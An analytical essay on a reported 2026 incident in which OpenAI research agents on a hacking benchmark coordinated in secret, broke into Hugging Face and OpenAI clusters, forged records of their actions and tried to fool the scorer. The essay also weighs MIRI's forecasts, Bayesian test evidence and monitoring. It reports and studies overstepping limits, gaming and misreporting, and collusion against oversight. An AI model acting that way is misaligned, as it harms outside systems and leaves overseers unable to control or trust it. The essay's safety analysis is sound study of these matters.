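Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Most of the damage came from agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

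Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents weren't supposed to discuss anything, but those that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages on a server they all used.

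OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. One was Greenblatt, who had argued with Barak about scheming the year before. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

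Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find data that would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had, and the attack gained them nothing.

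Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied private data and gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure. They recognised that this was outside their task. A few refused, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." But Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined in.

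Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access on July 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that the company disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible. The attack was already much weaker by July 13, because a large share of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why the runs ended.

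The remaining agents turned to OpenAI's own network. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests and removed the accounts the agents had created. On July 20 it realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model mainly responsible.

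*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations, in evaluations going back to April. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. That total shows the Hugging Face attack wasn't a freak event, but not whether agents are getting worse, since companies were also giving them far more work.

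### Failures that people saw and survived

The 2026 incidents fit Barak's forecast well. In May, one agent left a note asking whether others had a file it was missing. By the end of June, agents controlled the server they used for messages, and in July they broke into another company and then into part of OpenAI. The failures were visible and grew larger, and nobody died. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

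The agents also didn't behave like the patient schemer in MIRI's argument, which acts perfectly until it can win. They wrote their plans down where OpenAI could read them. They worked hard at forging the records of their actions, and about 7% of those whose transcripts the investigators examined managed it on a small scale. But they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI tries not to train models on what they write in their reasoning. If so, the advantage may not last, because GPT-6 Astra already has more control over its written reasoning.

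(The growth in harm happened within about ten weeks, mostly among agents running on closely related models. Barak was talking about growth from one generation of models to the next, so the incident fits his forecast without being the long series he had in mind.)

Kokotajlo's forecast did less well. OpenAI's agents did most of what he didn't expect. They worked against the company's controls, took over some of its computers, misused them and got caught. But they controlled one research cluster rather than a whole datacentre, and they acted to get a better score rather than power over the company. This was also a single case, whereas he had spoken of repeated ones. The part that matters most to his forecast rests on OpenAI's own account, because the independent investigation stopped at July 13. The podcaster Patel (2026) thinks the takeover inside OpenAI was even more concerning than the attack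 on Hugging Face, a view he gives in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*.

A survivable failure is useful only if people learn from it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and it made substantial changes. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and it is training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

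OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought but hadn't run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

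It also reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests that the research setting was much more dangerous than the public product. But even a reduction that large may not be enough when many agents are working. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven, and a single agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them for the rest.

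### Why the first fixes failed

The changes in August were OpenAI's second attempt. It had noticed something wrong in May and had tried to repair the damage in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another, then reached the internet | One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
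| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the shared server | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Nothing until the alert on July 19 |

The early July repair failed about a day after testing resumed. The cleanup after the attack on Hugging Face also came too late to prevent another breach. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Patel describes the episode as three successive "civilizations", each rebuilt from what was left of the one before.

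Yudkowsky has long predicted that developers would patch the faults they could see and that the patches would break. This looks like only a partial example, because he expects patches to break when the AI has become much more intelligent, and these broke when the agents were hardly more capable than before. OpenAI had closed particular routes through its software but had done nothing about the agents' inclination to look for others. The leaders in charge of the response in early July didn't understand how important the message board was. So the repair failed mostly because OpenAI didn't recognise an alignment problem, and the failure is little evidence of how well an alignment method would have worked.

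Optimists can take some comfort from that, since a company can improve its procedures much faster than anyone can discover a new science of alignment. But Barak's forecast that people will have many chances is reassuring only if they use them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. A participant in the 2025 discussion with Barak, who had worked on the same scheming research, predicted something close to this. He thought companies would tolerate more and more misalignment in a model as long as it was useful enough to make up for it. The research model's persistence made it valuable, but also kept its agents working on impossible tasks until they broke the rules.

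The response was also far too slow. A team at OpenAI first noticed the messages about eight weeks before it shut the tests down. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. The 30-minute rule is meant to close this gap. It would help against agents like these, but less against agents that could do the same damage in ten minutes.

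Training itself may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training went on to reward them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI thinks this began when models it had taught to cooperate on shared tasks also cooperated on tasks they were meant to do alone. The learned behaviour carried over very well to new conditions, where it was unwanted.

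It is too early to say how well the August changes work. Incidents continued after the attack on Hugging Face. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano told reporters in October that over the previous month AI systems had shown they could carry out sophisticated plans in the real world, including in a series of hacks.

### What the attack lacked

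Soares gave MIRI's reading of the incidents in his interview with Exame. He said that AIs learn tendencies more than they follow instructions, because training on hundreds of millions of hard problems teaches them whatever helps, including cheating and accumulating resources. He saw signs of this in models that escaped their test environments and attacked real systems. OpenAI's account of how the cheating grew during training supports him on this point.

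But he doesn't take people's recovery as a sign that they will recover next time, because he thinks today's AIs are safe only as long as an attempt to destroy humanity would fail.

That explanation is incomplete. As Zvi pointed out in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the agents succeeded in getting into the systems they targeted. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its model was responsible. People came through the attack easily because the agents' goals were so limited. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Today's AIs may well be too weak to destroy humanity, but the July agents weren't trying to, and the question that divides MIRI from its critics is whether stronger ones would try.

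Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks words like "rogue" confuse the matter. She attributes the attack to a faulty reward function, on a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do and given them access to do, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the guardrails. It replies that misalignment was always going to take this form, since the AI that turns the world into paperclips in the old thought experiment is also doing what somebody told it to do.

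Khlaaf is right that the break-in at another company required no hatred of people or secret plan, but a reward function that produces one is still a failure of alignment. The break-in is also better evidence than the shutdown tests, because nobody designed the situation to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. MIRI has argued for years that an AI will seek such things whatever its goal. These agents did so in pursuit of a test score, although OpenAI had trained their model to be unusually persistent.

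Christiano set out to describe how far this was from a takeover. He disputed much of Yudkowsky's list in 2022, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on OpenAI's safety and security committee. In November 2026, speaking only for himself, he gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto on the risk that AIs take control. He told his audience that the risk of a takeover within three years was high. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he said that any such number is subjective.

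He argued that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

The July agents put great effort into deceiving the scorer because they believed it would decide whether they passed. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents never gave deceiving humans as a reason for tampering with their records. But they had little reason to think about humans, since they expected a machine to mark their work. An agent that expected a person to check its work and fail it for cheating would have the same reason to deceive that person. This is an inference from how the July agents reasoned, and nobody has tested it on them. The investigators' remit did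 not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The second is harder to judge. Zvi summarises an interview in which Christiano said that humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a much later model, which he called GPT-10. The July agents gained control of the system that was evaluating them. A much stronger AI might do the same and then have to stop people from undoing it, which could lead it to take over the company and eventually more. Zvi, who largely agrees, calls this step a crux for many people and lists ways in which it might not happen. The AI might collect its reward and lose interest in the computers it had captured, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice while the damage was still easy to reverse.

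The July attack doesn't show which of these is more likely, because the agents never believed they had won. They kept going for days after finding the flags because they thought the scorer would reject them. If they had known the scorer would accept the flags, many would presumably have submitted them and stopped. A takeover needs an AI that is never satisfied with what it has secured, or one with a goal so large that it requires control of the world.

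### What the incidents change in the one-shot argument

The incidents don't affect the claims that failure becomes fatal at some level of capability and that no safe test can give an AI a real chance to overpower humanity. None of the agents had that chance, so none had to decide whether to take it. BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying that the harms so far were "very small-scale", but that similar behaviour in very powerful systems might cause irreversible harm.

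The incidents do affect the forecast that alignment won't carry over to systems above that level, partly weakening it and partly strengthening it. They make it less likely that the first serious sign of misalignment will also be the last, which weakens the version of MIRI's story in which every AI behaves well until it can win. People now have thousands of messages and more than a thousand transcripts from agents that cooperated against their developer's rules. Kokotajlo had asked for a survivable failure that resembled the unsurvivable kind, and researchers can study this one in detail.

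On the other hand, OpenAI had an easy version of the problem and still got it wrong several times. The agents wrote down what they were doing, used a server that OpenAI controlled, and did not try to resist when staff ended their runs. Yudkowsky's forecast concerns a much harder case, and it would be odd to become more optimistic about it because people struggled with an easier one. But they struggled largely because of neglect, so if OpenAI caught a few similar incidents within the hour, that would be a good reason to make the forecast less pessimistic.

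*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Cotra, who helped to investigate it, began by assuming that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had launched several others. She was astonished to find hundreds of supposedly isolated agents working together. If this was the last warning, the next agents to attempt something on this scale may already have learned to treat people as part of the problem. People would then have to apply the lessons of July to the two things that, by Christiano's account, the July agents lacked.

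## MIRI's forecasting record and the charge that its case cannot be tested

Before the summer of 2026, Barak and Kokotajlo had recorded their forecasts, so people could compare them with the attack. MIRI's critics complain that its authors seldom do this. The critics say MIRI predicts the end of the world and very little before it, so nobody could find out in time that it was wrong.

Barnett and colleagues charged in November 2025 that MIRI's case cannot be tested. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and their critics tell them it will destroy the world. They ask that a theory of how training shapes AI make testable predictions about existing AIs, and they don't demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, didn't predict that such capable models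 would be easy to make friendly, and then declared each surprise compatible with what they had always believed. Barnett and colleagues call this theology, and if their account is right, it is also a mark of what Lakatos called a degenerating programme.

Barnett had made a narrower complaint in 2024, in reply to MIRI's communications strategy. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% without a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He argued that a model of the world that justified such confidence should also yield new predictions about the years before the catastrophe. This version is fairer because people who claim to know more should be able to predict more, while someone who thinks extinction is merely possible doesn't need to forecast much else.

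The charge that MIRI's case cannot be tested matters most for the lag claim. That claim is about how training works and how a research field is doing, so it should have consequences for today's models.

### Predicting the end but not the middle

Yudkowsky has answered that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than what happens on the way. Readers of Barnett's comment gave examples. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 1/2^60, or about one in a billion billion. A chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, but can safely predict that it will win.

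Barnett agreed that such cases exist. He wrote that chemists can predict where a reaction will settle because they have strong evidence and theory, and that he had seen no comparable argument about AI. He also asked why anyone should picture humanity and AI as two players in a game that only one can win. The example of the atom supports his point about evidence, because physicists know the half-life from watching enormous numbers of similar atoms decay, while nobody has watched any civilisation build a superintelligence.

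Another reader observed that people who know how something will end can usually also say something about what will happen along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who expected Covid-19 to infect millions within five months also had forecasts for the second month. By this standard, MIRI should be able to forecast the things its theory is about, though it doesn't have to forecast which company will lead or when.

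MIRI has a better defence where its theory concerns a choice that AIs don't have yet. Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, though they consider such plotting the most natural prediction of MIRI's view. S.K., a forum user, replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so one that tried would gain nothing. That seems right, so the absence of attempts is very weak evidence either way. But the defence covers only takeover. A weak AI can gain a lot by cheating on a task or lying about its work, so the lag claim should still predict how often it will do so.

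A reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defended MIRI more generally. He said that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no empirical evidence. An argument can be good before anyone can test its conclusion, but it is only as certain as its premises, and several of MIRI's premises are about what training does to neural networks, which people can observe.

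### Whether the critics predict any more

Kokotajlo, who describes his views as like MIRI's but less extreme, thinks people misuse the word "unfalsifiable". He argues that people can only test a theory against another theory. If MIRI and its critics both expect AIs to grow more capable and behave mostly well until it is nearly too late, nothing that happens in the meantime can favour either side, and the critics' optimism is as untestable as MIRI's pessimism. He compared MIRI to someone who warns that a fire in a room will grow and kill the dog. So far, that person has predicted better than those who thought the fire would go out, but no better or worse than those who now agree that it will grow but think the dog will be fine.

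Someone objected that testing isn't always so symmetrical. If Jesus came again tomorrow, that would refute those who say he never will, but his absence tomorrow wouldn't refute those who say he will come someday. Kokotajlo answered that each day without him is slight evidence against the believers, and that enough such days add up. This is a good answer, but if each harmless generation of AI is likewise slight evidence against MIRI, MIRI's defenders should estimate how much each one counts.

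Kokotajlo is right that the critics can't win by default. But when two theories predict the same observations, those observations give no reason to change our confidence in either. MIRI's high figure and Barnett's low one must then come entirely from argument and prior judgement. Barnett bases his on the record of earlier technologies.

Another reader noticed that MIRI had apparently grown more confident over the years. He argued that if observations had caused this, different observations would have made it less confident, so its view must have been testable. A defender replied that a mathematician can learn something overnight without observing anything. Another defender listed observations that had made him more pessimistic, mostly that other people's reasons for hope had kept turning out to be poor. He predicted from these that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment.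 This prediction tests the half of the lag claim that concerns research, and it has held so far. But many optimists would have predicted the same, because they expect alignment to improve by trial and error, without a grand theory.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and a critic, Christiano, have at least once given probabilities for the same event. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems. Christiano published the terms of their bet in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky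 gave no figure for that.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight a listener gives to one forecaster relative to the other. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16/8), or exactly one bit. No gold would earn Christiano log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much.

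In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither model solved the sixth problem. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) says the outcome of the bet is not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem.

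But Christiano had given gold its own probability. Before the 2025 contest, he commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, to explain when he would concede. He would accept a credible announcement that an AI built before July 15 had fully solved enough problems within the time limit, even if the company had graded the answers itself. Yudkowsky won by that standard. Christiano's more detailed view also did well, because he had said a language model was especially unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, and the sixth problem was one.

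Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this. In July 2021, a few months before the discussion, the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043. But a 16% forecast still meant that a gold medal was unlikely, and one reader thought in 2022 that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability. The contest was also a poor measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

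The bet tested none of MIRI's three claims. An AI can win a medal for mathematics whether or not it has the goals its makers wanted. Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his estimate of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problem remained unsolved. The result therefore bears indirectly on how long people will have to learn from weaker systems, but it is not evidence that alignment lags behind. Mikhail Samin, who in 2023 had put the chance of gold by 2027 above 70%, recalled his successful forecast and said he was also more than 70% confident that AI would literally kill everyone. His success is a reason to listen to him about the speed of AI progress, but it hardly bears on whether AI will have goals that lead it to kill people.

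Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions. Both men tried to find a clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world, and their failure to find one supports Barnett's complaint. Christiano did offer a bet on economic growth. He gave more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation pushed growth above 10% a year. Yudkowsky could win that bet early only if the end looked so close that there was no time left for the growth. He would lose if the four years happened with everyone still alive, which would count against his view that AI becomes lethal before it has transformed the economy.

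(Yudkowsky made a stranger bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms are fair to someone who puts the chance at 50%. If Yudkowsky loses, he will have been wrong about timing, but the three claims set no date.)

### What MIRI wrote about language models

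MIRI's early ideas about how people would build AGI now look wrong. Critics recall that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself, that he mocked the neural-network approach, and that he played down the importance of computing power. Kokotajlo partly defends him, saying that better algorithms account for roughly half of recent progress. These mistakes concern the route to powerful AI, so they don't refute the lag claim, just as the Olympiad result doesn't confirm it. But they do weaken the suggestion that MIRI understands intelligence well enough that others should defer to it.

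Some of MIRI's early predictions were right but safe. A reader of its first blog post, from 2007, extracted the predictions that an AI could earn money, be charismatic, and do interesting things over the internet without a body. All have come true. But the reader pointed out that even if the Claude of 2025 had no charisma, that wouldn't have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

In July 2020 Yudkowsky commented on a conversation in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, failed to learn which strings of brackets were balanced. He wondered on Twitter whether this might be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it was. The simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at the task. He offered the idea only as a possibility, but it shows how easily someone who expects concealment can see it in an ordinary failure. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4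 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get. This concession was about capabilities and did not change any of the three claims.

MIRI's record bears on the lag claim in one place. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. Its owner wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and the machine blows up the building and hurls her body out. One of MIRI's critics wrote in 2024 that language models are helpful genies that basically do what people want, and that their arrival was a surprise on the old view. MIRI's writers reply that they doubted a superintelligence would care about people's wishes, but never doubted that it would understand them. Bensinger had already argued in 2013 that a superintelligent genie would know what people meant and not care.

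The reply is fair, but it doesn't account for the fact that today's models usually act on what people mean, as well as understanding it. Soares predicted in 2022 that AIs would score increasingly well on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, but by then companies were already training language models to be helpful. To the extent that MIRI's earlier writings left the matter open, the lag claim should lose some credibility, because an outcome favours a theory that made it likely over one that merely allowed it. Suppose that in 2015 the optimists' theory gave capable, friendly chatbots an 80% chance and MIRI's gave them 40%. The arrival of such chatbots would then favour the optimists' theory by 2 to 1, even though it was compatible with both.

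### What a passed test is worth

That calculation uses Bayes' rule, which also shows how much anyone should learn from a safety test. The rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a result = odds before × (chance of that result if aligned / chance of that result if misaligned).

Suppose a robustly aligned model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a misaligned model passes it 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, or one half. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model is aligned should move to about 51% after a pass and to about 33% after a failure. It takes about thirteen passes to offset one failure.

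Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as hardly any evidence while counting six kinds of bad behaviour in support of their theory. The example shows that this can be reasonable, because failures are rarer than passes and so each one can change a person's opinion much more without biasing it overall.

But the passes are evidence too. Six independent failures, taken alone, favour misalignment by 2^6, or 64 to 1. If they came from 120 tests, the other 114 passes favour alignment by about 475 to 1, and all the results together favour alignment by about 7 to 1. Six failures in 120 tests is the rate expected of an aligned model in this example. Nobody can do this calculation for Yudkowsky and Soares's six examples, because they don't give the total number of tests.

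Passes also add up only if they are independent. Twenty independent passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.06, together favour alignment by about 3 to 1. But suppose one hidden fact about a model, such as whether it can recognise tests, decides whether it passes all twenty or fails them all. The last nineteen passes then add nothing to the first, and all twenty together favour alignment by only 1.06 to 1.

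In a more realistic case, some misaligned models hide perfectly and pass everything, while the rest pass each test independently 90% of the time. Aligned models still fail one test in twenty by accident. The value of twenty straight passes then depends heavily on how many misaligned models can hide:

| Share of misaligned models that hide perfectly | What twenty straight passes favour |
|---|---|
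| 0% | alignment, by 2.9 to 1 |
| 10% | alignment, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 27% | neither |
| 50% | misalignment, by 1.6 to 1 |

In the last row, a perfect record is suspicious because an honest model would probably have failed at least one test. So two people who disagree about how likely a misaligned model is to hide its misalignment can see the same twenty passes and reasonably become more trusting in one case and less trusting in the other.

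If misaligned models pass a test exactly as often as aligned ones, neither passing nor failing it is evidence of whether a model is aligned. Anyone who dismisses good behaviour on a test for this reason must also dismiss bad behaviour on the same test.

### Whether MIRI has said how well misalignment hides

MIRI may therefore discount good behaviour, provided it says roughly how often a misaligned model would behave well. It has given reasons to expect this often, such as the training that makes chatbots sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone could dismiss any behaviour in this way, just as someone could say that a colleague's homemade cookies might be a plot to poison the office. But people know from long experience that almost no colleagues are poisoners, so they don't need the cookies as evidence that this one is harmless. With AIs, how common misalignment is remains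 in dispute.

There is reason to expect some hiding, but MIRI's main texts don't estimate how much. Their examples suggest that current models hide misalignment poorly. The July agents are further evidence of this, since they wrote their plans where OpenAI could read them. If today's misaligned models blackmail engineers and cheat where users can see it, then a model that doesn't do these things has given real, if modest, evidence of being better aligned. Yudkowsky has good reasons to think that stronger AIs will hide better, but if he argues this, he would have to say at roughly what level of ability it begins, because good behaviour below that level should count for more than he allows.

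He could also say that today's models aren't hiding anything, and that their good behaviour is real but won't survive a large enough change in conditions. That fits Soares's argument better, but he would then need to estimate how large the change must be, and a "sharp left turn" at some unknown future level doesn't provide that estimate. A defender of the 2025 book accepted that it would be fair to criticise a pessimist who had predicted that every AI of Claude's size would be obviously sociopathic. This clarifies what MIRI's theory doesn't predict about current models, but leaves open what it does predict about them.

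MIRI has only partly answered the charge that its case cannot be tested. Its researchers have explained why a pass may be weak evidence, and some of them did so before the results came in. But they haven't said how weak, so they can still decide afterwards how much a pass should count. Their critics haven't done much better. Barnett and colleagues offer the lack of murderous plots as evidence against MIRI without estimating how many plots a misaligned but weak AI would make. S.K.'s answer, that it would make almost none, is at least as plausible.

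Researchers can measure part of what is missing by training a model to have a bad goal, giving it to testers who don't know the goal, and counting how often the usual tests expose it. The result would apply only to models of about that ability and to bad goals instilled on purpose. But MIRI could write down beforehand what rate it expects, and how fast it expects that rate to fall as models improve.

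## What MIRI has said would change its mind

In the autumn of 2025, Barak asked Yudkowsky and others whether any evidence from current AIs would change their estimate of the chance that AIs would seem perfectly helpful until the day they took over. He suspected that nothing would. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he wrote that all progress on alignment would be evidence from Before, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect to carry over to After. He had the impression that no amount of such progress would change their view, and he called this way of thinking "anti empirical".

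### A ladder in the dark

An analogy in the book seems to support him. In it, AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark, and nobody knows where it ends. Each rung gives them five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone.

On such a ladder, each safe rung makes the next one more likely to explode. Suppose the top is equally likely to be any of the first ten rungs. The first rung then has a 1 in 10 chance of exploding. After eight safe rungs, only two possibilities remain, so the ninth has a 1 in 2 chance.

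A climber who didn't assume there was a fatal rung might judge the danger from experience. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for someone who starts out knowing nothing about how risky each rung is. After *n* safe rungs, the chance that the next one goes wrong is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 2 at the start and 1 in 10 after eight safe rungs. This climber is therefore much less afraid after eight rungs, while the climber who assumed there was a fatal one is much more afraid.

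So Barak is right that uneventful progress can't reassure anyone who is sure that the ladder has a top. But the analogy assumes that every rung feels the same until one explodes. A reader asked Barak what experience with AI counted against the analogy, and whether he meant that AIs had become safer. He said he didn't mean that, and repeated his forecast of visible, growing failures, which would give warning before a catastrophe.

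Barak also named evidence that would move him towards Yudkowsky and Soares, such as AIs crossing some threshold and then behaving completely strategically, or a new method of reaching any level of intelligence without more computing power. People could observe either before a catastrophe, at least if the strategic AIs were not yet good at hiding.

People at MIRI do count some evidence from Before. Duncan Sabien, who works there, wrote that MIRI's core predictions about how current machines would be misaligned are coming true, citing emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies. If current AIs can confirm a prediction, they could also have failed to confirm it, so Sabien's remark partially answers the charge. It would be a fuller answer if he had said how much less deception and hacking current AIs would have had to show for the result to count against MIRI.

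### Near-zero failures and GPT-2 Small

One participant did answer Barak's question. They wanted companies to get close to zero failures on every alignment-related task within a model's abilities before making more capable models. Models would almost never refuse a proper request, grant an improper one, trigger a psychosis, delete a whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. Alternatively, humans could fully understand GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model. Either would substantially change the participant's expectations and make the world seem much saner to them, but probably wouldn't change their overall view.

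The writer presented this as "my" view and didn't claim to speak for MIRI, so it isn't a condition that MIRI has accepted. Even MIRI's employees don't always speak for it. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, one of them described a comment as more an employee's opinion than MIRI's position, and said they couldn't speak for Soares or Yudkowsky. Still, the answer is more specific than anything in MIRI's main texts, and researchers could check it with AIs that can't hurt anyone.

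Showing that an AI almost never fails would take a great deal of testing. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Even if none had been flagged, OpenAI could only have said that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 18,000. At that rate, an AI that handled a billion tasks a year would still fail about 55,000 times. To show that the rate was below one in a million, OpenAI would need about three million clean trials, which would be expensive but possible.

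The writer was content to judge the companies by their own tests, since they were already doing poorly on them. Another participant objected that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will treat every fall in the rate as progress, whether or not they have fixed the underlying problem. The writer agreed that this was a serious concern and said that even complete success on the tests would leave other problems unsolved.

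Near-zero failure is a fair thing to demand before going further, though it sounds like moving the goalposts. The writer was being asked to believe that current methods would work in very hard cases when they didn't yet work in easy ones. Someone who fails an easy exam will probably fail a hard one, but passing the easy exam doesn't show that they would pass the hard one. Near-zero failure would therefore bear on the lag claim only at the level of capability where people test it.

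GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has only 124 million parameters, very few by current standards, but fully understanding it would still be a large task. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research worked out how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their explanation involved 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another. It covered one narrow skill, and did so imperfectly. Full understanding would mean explaining everything the model can do. People could test their explanation by using it to predict what the model would write in cases they hadn't studied.

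*The Problem*, MIRI's own introduction, gives less weight to this kind of evidence than the writer did. It says the prospects would be grim even if effective interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a neural network, were within reach. It argues that AIs have no separate circuits for badness that developers could remove, because what looks like seeking power in one setting looks like commendable initiative in another. And if developers reject every AI whose thoughts alarm them, they may select for AIs whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

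These are good reasons to doubt that developers could fix an AI by reading its mind, but weaker reasons to doubt that reading its mind would help them survive. If a tool reliably showed that an AI planned to kill everyone, developers could switch the AI off before it acted and try something else, which would give them a kind of retry. But the tool would have to be reliable on an AI more capable than any they had tested it on.

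### Being wrong in the right direction

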